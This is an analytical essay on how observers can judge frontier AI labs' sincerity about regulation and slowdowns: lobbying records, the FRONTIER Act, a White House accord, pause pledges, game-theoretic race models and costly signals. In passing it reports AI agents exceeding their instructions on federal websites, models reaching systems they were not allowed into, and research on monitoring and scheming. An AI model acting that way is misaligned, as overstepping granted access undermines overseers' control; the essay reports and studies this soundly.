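A lab that announces its support for sensible regulation may want to bring in a rule, shape one that is coming anyway, or make one seem unnecessary. Because the announcement is consistent with all three aims, it is nearly useless as a clue to which one the lab has. The details of what the lab writes and what its lobbyists do are better clues.

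| Aim | What the lab would write | What the lab would do |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in a rule | A specific duty, with an enforcer and a penalty | Lobby for a bill early and oppose amendments that weaken it |
| Shape a rule | Detailed thresholds and definitions, and a view on which government should act | Endorse parts of bills, mostly where something is likely to pass |
| Make a rule seem unnecessary | Praise for voluntary measures and warnings about lost innovation | Offer new pledges when a bill advances, and oppose the bill |

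A lab can pursue different aims in different places. For example, it might ask Congress for a national rule mainly to override a stricter one in California, so an observer needs to know its position in both places.

### Public words and lobbying

Federal lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but not which side it took. Letters to legislators and formal comments to agencies are more informative because they put a position in writing.

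OpenAI's written positions have changed a lot. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. A month later, *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act. In August 2024, the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and audits for the largest models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill.

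In March 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the federal rules the company preferred in proposals to the White House science office (Lehane, 2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that companies would voluntarily let a federal institute review their models and in return would get protection from liability, including preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law. Lehane said in an interview that avoiding "the state stuff" should be part of a company's reward for participating. When a company opposes a binding state rule because it wants a federal one, then proposes a voluntary federal one, it appears to be trying to avoid binding rules.

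In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI warned Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety" (OpenAI, 2025). SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

By June 2026 OpenAI was praising SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed building a national framework out of them, a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes this as a backup plan to get state laws the industry could accept, adopted because its push for friendly federal legislation was failing. If so, OpenAI was using its praise to shape regulation. But the Illinois law also requires outside audits, and OpenAI's endorsement of it pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of the advocacy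 group Encode, who had little reason to flatter OpenAI because it had subpoenaed him a year earlier.

On September 9, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national requirements. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI also backed four California bills that day, two of which Newsom had signed the day before. OpenAI's endorsements of those two came too late to help them pass, though the company may have supported them privately earlier.

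Anthropic has been more consistent, but it has also tried to soften bills.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it | Asked for weaker enforcement, then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| SB 53 (2025) | Opposed it at first, then pushed to toughen it | Endorsed it before it passed |
| Federal preemption | Sought it in 2025 in return for voluntary testing | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but later drafted a bill that would override many of them |
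| Mandatory outside audits | Backed them in Illinois and in Congress in 2026 | Proposed them in June 2026, with a government power to block releases |
| Political money | Its president helps fund a group that wants preemption | Gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards |

Anthropic asked for SB 1047 to limit California's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred, and to hold the developer liable if careless precautions led to a catastrophe. In June 2026, Amodei said the company had been cautious in those years because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. This argument is reasonable, but a lab that simply disliked the bill could have made it too. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is better evidence of its intent, because the company backed the bill while it could still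 fail and other large labs were resisting it.

Political spending sometimes conflicts with a lab's public statements. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) contrasts OpenAI's efforts to win over the states with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund with no limit on donations) that is trying to preempt state AI laws with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The super PAC campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's safety law, the RAISE Act, which OpenAI has publicly praised as part of the foundation for federal rules. The money is Brockman's own, so it doesn't prove what the company wants, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill would probably give more weight to the campaign than to the praise.

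Google opposed SB 1047 and in 2025 asked the White House to support preempting state laws on frontier models. Meta also opposed the bill and has since put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs, which back industry-friendly candidates. Musk supported SB 1047, although it would have applied to xAI.

### The FRONTIER Act

On September 15, 2026, Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment of AI developers.

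The bill, H.R. 9925, comes from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and has cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards (short reports on each model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and a cosponsor, Lori Trahan, had gone further in June with a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years.

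In March 2025 OpenAI offered voluntary testing in exchange for relief from state laws. Eighteen months later it was willing to accept compulsory audits as part of a bill that would provide similar relief. This is a real concession, and easier to measure than a change in tone. A company would also make it if it had concluded that some rule was inevitable and wanted a single national one.

The endorsement carried little risk for OpenAI that month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported the next day, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that the chance for Congress to act before the midterms had essentially gone. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. If Obernolte reintroduces his, OpenAI's lobbying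 on the details will be more informative than its September statement, because a company that endorses "parts" of a bill is still free to oppose the rest.

### The White House Accord

Two weeks after that roundtable, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signers as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

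1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

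The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The clause on hacking is the most pointed, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had got into systems they weren't supposed to reach. The auditors report to the company's own board, so the public might never hear of a bad result. Since almost every leading American lab signed, an observer can infer very little from a signature about which labs are committed.

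Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", so the phrase alone doesn't show that Amodei was calling for legislation. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as calling the accord "a start" and not the last thing the companies would do. Amodei had published a proposal for binding federal rules three months earlier, and Meta was financing candidates who favor light regulation. Those records are a better guide than the phrase to what each man hoped would follow the accord.

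### The planned standards body

OpenAI disclosed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set standards for AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July called for the United States to create a mostly industry-funded organization to test the most powerful models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, notes that talks were under way before the alarm of early September, so the companies didn't invent the plan to calm that month's headlines.

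According to The Straits Times, the safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organization funded by its members, but federal law requires most brokers to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the labs plan to set up their body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would be funded like FINRA but would lack the powers that make brokers obey. The labs may have had no alternative, since an administration that doesn't want to regulate AI is unlikely to supervise a regulator.

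Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behavior by themselves. Someone also has to set measurement standards, tell the right outsiders about failed tests and make companies fix what the testers find. The most useful thing to learn about the new body will therefore be what happens to a lab that fails a test.

### A first step toward law, or a substitute for it

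Voluntary measures can make a law easier to pass by training auditors and showing legislators which tests work. A lab that already pays for audits would also lose little from a law requiring them, and might gain if the law forced its rivals to pay too. The White House accord says that its measures may eventually belong in laws or regulations.

Voluntary measures can remove the reason to pass a law. Suppose a strict law would prevent 10 units of harm, and passing it would take political effort equivalent to 6 units, so legislators would think it worthwhile. If a voluntary accord already prevents 5 units, the law would prevent only 5 more, which no longer justifies the effort. Companies might spend only 1 unit complying with the accord, compared with 4 for the law.

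The public isn't necessarily worse off. In this example it gets 5 units of protection without a political fight, compared with a net 4 from the law (10 minus 6). But if the accord appears to provide 5 units and really provides 1, legislators will still drop the law and the public will be worse off. Whether self-regulation is a good substitute therefore depends on whether outsiders can check how well it works.

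The government's intentions matter as much as the companies'. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The White House had also proposed its own policy framework, which would preempt state laws without creating new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). For this administration, the accord looks like a substitute for regulation. A lab that sees it as a first step toward regulation would have to show that by lobbying for a bill that made the same four layers compulsory. The FRONTIER Act already covers some of them, so each signer could lobby for it.

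### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that federal legislation on frontier AI should rest on five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Labs must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Government and industry must pace the frontier of AI.

The first three are close to the FRONTIER Act, which Rubio-Licht says would also require labs to embed outside evaluators. The last two go well beyond the act. Amodei also said that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time, so he openly presented self-regulation as a stage on the way to law.

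His June essay was more specific about enforcement. He compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favoritism.

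Anthropic's position on preemption is harder to reconcile with its reputation. In 2025 it publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but its leaked draft bill would have overridden a great deal of state law. A company could consistently oppose preemption that leaves no rules in place and accept preemption in exchange for a strong federal law. Anthropic's critics dispute that its draft was strong enough to justify that exchange.

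### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to those labs choosing them. Discussing OpenAI's requests to Congress, Stanciuc observes that companies that ask for rules usually have a particular kind in mind.

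The charge is usually about costs. Suppose every AI developer had to pay $30 million a year for audits. That would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 30% of the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. A cynical large lab would sponsor such a rule, so its support would not be evidence of sincerity. Sponsoring a rule that costs the lab several billion dollars and spares small companies is much stronger evidence, because a lab that didn't care about safety would have no reason to ask for it.

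The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on this test. Its duties grow with the size of the developer, and Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, says it targets only a handful of companies. OpenAI's requests include prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. That rule would have been uncomfortable for OpenAI in particular, which was about to disclose that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites.

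Preemption does much worse, because it relieves the largest labs of duties in several states at once, and a lab would want that whether or not it cared about safety. Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules also holds even if the costs fall entirely on large companies. Three labs that design the tests can choose ones their own models pass, even without being dishonest, because people tend to test for problems they have already solved.

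Limits on the speed of AI development are harder to judge. Unlike a cap on model capability, which holds back the leaders, a cap on how fast each company can improve would preserve their lead while the law lasted. Amodei's fourth principle would restrict the self-improvement that Anthropic told investors it needs to compete. This would be a significant sacrifice if rivals abroad ignored the limit, but a smaller one if everyone obeyed it.

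A lab's request for a strict rule is also weaker evidence of commitment when the rule is unlikely to pass. A rule that would cost a lab $5 billion but has a 2% chance of passing has an expected cost of only $100 million, which an uncommitted lab might accept to look responsible. Such requests were therefore weaker evidence in September 2026, when Congress was about to leave for the elections, than they would have been with a vote the following week.

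### When the government rejects the warning

Warning about AI carried a more immediate risk in 2026, because the president had dismissed the danger as a hoax. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". Huang, by contrast, called the predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible" at a conference in Los Angeles, where Trump phoned him while he was on stage. An administration can reward or punish AI companies through contracts, export permits and investigations, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

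An angry president would hurt both committed and uncommitted labs, so that harm alone doesn't distinguish them. But only a committed lab values what it gets in return, a better chance that governments will act on the danger. An uncommitted lab could look responsible at less risk by, for example, signing the president's accord and otherwise keeping quiet. Amodei's request in June is particularly hard to explain as self-interest, because he asked that a government led by Trump have the power to block Anthropic's products. He may have expected Congress never to grant it, but his insistence on protections against favoritism suggests he had thought about what would happen if it did.

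The political risk of asking for regulation also depends on who is expected to govern next. Two days before the midterms, Axios predicted that AI companies would face a harsher Washington afterward, and reported on OpenAI's plans for that period. A lab that expected its critics to gain power had good reason to ask for regulation in September, even if doing so annoyed the White House. A lab's requests to a Congress ready to pass strict rules will therefore be better evidence of what it wants than anything it told the current Congress.

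## What labs tell rivals

By the autumn of 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring all American labs to slow down together. A lab that wanted to slow down without falling behind therefore had to persuade its rivals to slow down too. Those rivals had good reason to be suspicious, because any lab gains when the others slow down, whether or not it intends to slow down itself.

### The slowing-down game

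Suppose two equally matched labs each decide whether to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. The table gives invented payoffs, with Lab A's first.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both labs do best if both slow. But if Lab A thinks Lab B will slow with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Slowing is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. At 60%, Lab A expects 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing, so it races even though it thinks Lab B will probably slow. More rivals raise this threshold. With three rivals, any of which could spoil the result by racing, Lab A would need to be about 87% sure of each, assuming they decide independently.

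Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a different game. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so even complete trust wouldn't prevent a race. The labs would be in a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3. With the payoffs in the table, trust is enough to prevent a race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the contest between countries to build superintelligence a "trust dilemma". Which game the labs are in depends on how much each would value being alone in front, which outsiders can't observe.

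If trust is the problem, one lab could announce, "We will slow if you do." The game theorist Robert Aumann explained in 1990 why this alone is weak evidence of the lab's intent. A lab that means to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival slows and only 2 if its rival races, so it also wants the rival to slow. It is therefore about as likely to make the announcement as a lab that means to keep its word (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

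A lab that is convinced its rival will slow down does best by slowing down too, so it would want to keep its own promise to do so once both labs believed it. Announcing a slowdown might therefore help two labs that already nearly trust each other.

Aumann's argument also implies that a lab's refusal to slow down is more believable than its agreement to do so. A lab that planned to race would do better to hide its plan, so one that openly refuses to slow down is probably telling the truth.

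### Why rivals discount warnings

A lab could show its rivals evidence of danger instead of making promises. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, explains why this can also fail. In the model, two competing labs each have a private early warning system, meaning tests and monitoring that should reveal a danger before it does harm. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because they are racing, each may suspect the other of exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

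The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Labs wait for too high a risk before acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. To use invented numbers, suppose the safety project reduces a lab's payoff by 10 units and would prevent an accident that would reduce it by 100. If both labs start the project, it is worth doing once the risk of an accident passes 10%. A lab that starts alone loses another 30 units by falling behind its rival, so it waits until the risk passes 40%. When both labs' warning systems show a 25% risk, the labs would gain by starting together, but neither starts.

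Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past. Two labs that were racing at 25% would keep racing, while two that were already working on the project at 25% would keep working on it, provided each expected that if it quit, the other would too.

Sharing the evidence might free them, but the paper's other main result is that selective disclosure can destroy trust in that evidence. Suppose half of all tests on a dangerous model give an alarming result, and so do 10% of tests on a safe one. If a lab announces a single test in advance and publishes whatever it finds, an alarming result has a likelihood ratio of 5. If it runs 20 tests and publishes only the worst result, that result will almost always be alarming for a dangerous model, but it will also be alarming 88% of the time for a safe one, so the ratio falls to about 1.1. Rivals who can't tell how many tests the lab ran have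 to discount its honest warnings too.

According to the paper, rivals find a warning most credible when they are close to being able to verify it themselves. This is a problem for the leading lab, which may see a danger first, when its rivals are least able to check. The problem was smaller in the Hugging Face attack, because METR investigated it. The paper also assesses how well current warning systems resist strategic manipulation and gives a simple procedure for scoring warnings. The procedure is based on a published safety case for scheming, which is a structured argument that a model isn't covertly working against its developers.

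Even an accident that everyone can see may not make rival labs slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that a limited disaster changes little unless it also changes what the racers stand to gain or lose, for instance by leading governments to impose liability. A disaster like this can even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. OpenAI did pause after the Hugging Face attack, but it was the lab that had the accident, and the model's prediction is mainly about the other developers.

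### Warnings that speed rivals up

A rival that believes a warning may respond by going faster. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) studies a lab that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability and can publish it or keep quiet. Publishing helps defenders, for example by letting software companies patch their products. But dangerous abilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival can also infer that the lab is ahead and try to catch up.

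Advanced labs lose most when a competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet about alarming evidence more often than other labs do. The competitor knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress. In Ding's model, these effects can balance so that the competitor speeds up more often while the mix of labs issuing warnings stays the same. Suppose 60% of labs with alarming evidence are advanced, and the competitor wants to speed up only if it thinks a warning is more likely than not to come from one of them. With one set of invented values for the labs' gains and losses, 10% of advanced labs and 15% of the others publish, and the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings. If the reward for publishing rises by half, those shares rise to 15% and 22.5%, and the competitor speeds up after three-quarters of warnings. Exactly half the warnings come from advanced labs in both cases,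 so someone who looked only at who was publishing would miss the change in the competitor's response.

Ding shows that if a lab's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would also hurt the lab, its warnings reduce the risk overall, because it has already weighed the danger of provoking its competitor. This guarantee can fail when the lab also benefits from warning in other ways, such as praise or easier recruiting. It might then publish some warnings that do more harm than good.

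Real cases offer some evidence that labs react to rivals' safety warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own program for giving security specialists access to its models. Ding cautions that whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule can't be determined from public records. Anthropic also published test scores, so OpenAI didn't have to infer progress from the warning. There is better evidence that labs react to news of progress in general. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

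### Replies to the September essay

When Amodei called for slower progress on September 12, the heads of three rival labs agreed with him within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times.

| Who replied | Reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, 11 a.m. | "Dario is right" | He signed the White House accord |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 12:30 p.m. | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, paused training and held back a model |
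| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 7 p.m. | "The details need working through, but the direction is correct" | Google signed the accord and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on the standards body he had proposed |

OpenAI did the most, but it is hard to credit the essay for much of it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had already reported a pause in the company's frontier training on August 18. Altman's announcement that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 came out on the same day as the essay, but he had given the interview the day before. The late September pause followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had entered government websites. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company then held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own researchers' concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite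 meet the bar."

All this suggests that OpenAI will slow down when its own systems misbehave. Before relying on OpenAI, Anthropic would also need to know whether it will slow down because Anthropic has. A small test came on November 30. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after Amodei postponed Anthropic's next training run, Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such a proposal gives Anthropic much less assurance than a matching delay would.

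Musk's earlier record illustrates Aumann's point. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause for six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. He had warned about AI for years and may have been sincere, but he was about to enter the race and would have gained from the pause either way, so his signature showed little about what his own lab would do. The White House accord is also weak evidence, because it sets no limit on speed.

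Other executives declined. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Zuckerberg argues that each lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely by itself, and Huang, whose company sells the chips, says market forces are enough. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, welcomed deliberate pacing but didn't want a handful of companies to control it. Zuckerberg's refusal matters most strategically, because any lab willing to slow down only if every frontier lab did now had a public reason to think one of them wouldn't.

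That night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The challenge is fair, but his conclusion is flawed. In the slowing-down game, even a perfectly sincere lab races if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to slow down, so racing doesn't show that its call for a slowdown was insincere. A lab that slows down anyway passes a demanding test of sincerity, which Anthropic's November delay partly meets.

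### How antitrust law shapes the conversation

Labs would prefer a common rule to slowing down one at a time. Using an illustrative model, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three racing labs would pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, and that a common rule on research would lengthen it to 69 months. One lab slowing down alone has a much smaller effect.

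The simplest way for labs to set a common rule would be to sign an agreement, but that may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a judge might treat a pause that way. A lab that pauses by itself faces little legal risk because it has agreed to nothing. The features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for defecting, would also prove an illegal agreement. Safety may be no defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument of an association of engineers that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition endangered the public.

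Labs therefore have a reason to talk to each other through essays and posts, which also reach officials and customers and can pass as contributions to a public debate. This is less risky than meeting privately, but it still carries some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, because it had used a call with stock analysts to invite its only major rival to end a price war. The regulator thought the rival, not investors, was the call's real audience.

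Four consumers made a similar accusation against the AI labs on September 18. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that in their complaint they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs don't object to each company deciding on its own to slow down.

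Observers should account for this legal risk when they read the labs' statements. Amodei calls Anthropic's steps "unilateral" in both the September and the November essay. The word sounds generous, but an antitrust lawyer would also choose it. Any vagueness about what rivals should do, or about when a pause would end, may come from lawyers too. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. This is slightly more informative than his original agreement because it exposed the company to a lawsuit with triple damages, when someone who only wanted to seem cooperative could have cited the legal risk as a reason to wait.

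Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also approached Congress and regulators about a broad legal exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In September, Amodei had written about a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The narrow waiver would be enough for a committed lab, whereas a broad exemption would also be useful to companies that wanted to compete less.

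### Signals of benign intent

A lab may want to reassure its rivals as well as warn them. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, argued before that year's US election that developers cut corners partly because they fear others are doing so. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* defines a developer as benign if it isn't a significant danger to outsiders. Outsiders should be highly confident that it won't cause a catastrophe by accident or let someone else cause one, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning harm. If its plans changed, there should be visible signs early enough for others to act.

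All this is hard to prove without giving away trade secrets or weakening security. Brundage suggests using neutral auditors, who would confirm a claim without revealing the evidence, and exchanging information in small reciprocal steps. He would also pay whistleblowers anywhere in the world to expose false claims. His model for a trial run is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways to monitor each other's underground nuclear explosions.

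Countries have the same problem with more at stake. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes two obstacles to reassuring America's adversaries about how it would use a decisive lead in AI. The first is a power shift. A sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the country could gain once it has the lead, so an aggressive government could make that sacrifice to feign restraint while it waits.

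The slowing-down game shows the same difficulty for labs. Suppose a committed lab has the payoffs in the table, but an uncommitted one gets 5 for racing alone. Either type gets 2 if both labs race. To make its rival slow, the committed lab would sacrifice up to 2 units at the outset and the uncommitted lab up to 3, so the rival can't use a sunk cost to tell which type it faces. Tied hands work better, because a penalty of just over 1 unit for racing after a promise to slow would make the uncommitted lab keep its word. But if racing alone were worth 500, the penalty would have to exceed 496, and few institutions could impose one that large.

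The other obstacle the paper identifies is that a country's intentions can change with its leaders or as it nears dominance. Governments usually bind themselves with public promises, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking one made to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious before the two negotiate. Amodei objects that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. A short pause within that lead would be safer but less convincing. Chinese officials could also interpret a pause as fear. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a front-runner that is likely to win may still pause because it fears catastrophe.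 That interpretation would not undermine Lifland's aim, since China would conclude that the Americans believe their own warnings.

### Conditional pledges

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". In the game, a lab that slows unconditionally gets 0 if its rival races, while a lab that slows only after its rival does gets at least 2. A conditional pledge therefore carries little risk for a committed lab, and no more for one that expects never to have to act on it.

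Two labs can both make this pledge honestly and still keep racing, because each is waiting for the other to stop. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) summarizes *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that studies this waiting. When firms can monitor each other well, each would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Better monitoring can therefore make things worse at first, because it makes waiting easier. Stopping becomes worthwhile only once monitoring is fast enough. If trust is too low, the firms race until disaster.

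A pledge that has taken effect can also collapse without either lab acting in bad faith. Suppose two labs have slowed down, and each month each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has sped up. The chance of at least one false alarm within a year is about 71%. The lab that speeds up again would say its rival broke the pact, the rival would deny it, and an outsider might never learn who was right. Some safety frameworks let a lab relax its precautions if a competitor goes ahead without them, which creates the same kind of dispute.

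Labs could draft their pause pledges better. Anthropic itself says a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." A pledge could also specify who pauses first and for how long. A lab that goes first with a short pause limits what it can lose to a rival that keeps racing, and gives the rival something to match.

When a lab makes a conditional pledge to slow down, an observer can learn more from what it does about the condition than from the pledge itself. A lab that wants to slow down needs a condition that rivals can meet and outsiders can check, so it should be willing to fund verification methods and be inspected first. A condition that nobody can verify is ideal for a lab that intends to race. Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators before its rivals had to do so is modest evidence that it wants its condition met, though its rivals would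 still need some way to learn what those evaluators find.

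## What a safety decision costs the lab

A lab that slows down without waiting for its rivals gives something up, and how much it gives up affects how far an observer should believe the lab. Labs rarely publish the amount. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. Outsiders have to estimate the loss themselves, and it helps to start by identifying what kind of loss it is.

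### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can make a threat or promise believable. It can tie its hands, usually by committing itself in public, so that backing down would embarrass it. Or it can sink costs, for example by moving troops to a border, which is expensive whether or not they fight. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023, applies both ideas to AI and adds installment costs and reducible costs. The four kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount.

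| Kind of cost | When the lab pays | Does later conduct change it? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the lab pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test every model |
| Sunk | At the outset | No | Building a testing facility |
| Installment | Later, often repeatedly | No | Letting outsiders verify its systems year after year |
| Reducible | At the outset | Yes, the lab can earn some of it back | Research into models that people can interpret |

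The table adapts CSET's examples. Tied hands are usually more useful than sunk costs for telling labs apart, because only a lab that plans to break its word expects a penalty.

Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war, since a leader who can't back down sometimes has to fight. Similarly, if a lab promises to run a certain test before every release and the test turns out to be useless, the lab must either keep running it or look as if it is cheating.

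In theory, a lab pays installment costs whatever happens, but a company can usually cancel a verification program once it has been praised for it. Observers therefore have to keep checking that the company is still paying for the program.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but did not release it until March 2023. CSET interpreted this delay as a costly signal of restraint. In its view, Anthropic showed that it would not join the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off by accepting the loss of future revenue, which CSET classed as an installment cost. CSET thought OpenAI's GPT-4 system card was a less successful signal of commitment to safety, partly because ChatGPT's release had overshadowed it.

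Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report, was also on OpenAI's board. The *New York Times* reported that Altman reproached her for seeming to criticize OpenAI and praise a competitor while federal regulators were investigating OpenAI. She defended the report as academic analysis. She later voted with the board's majority to dismiss Altman, and left the board after he returned.

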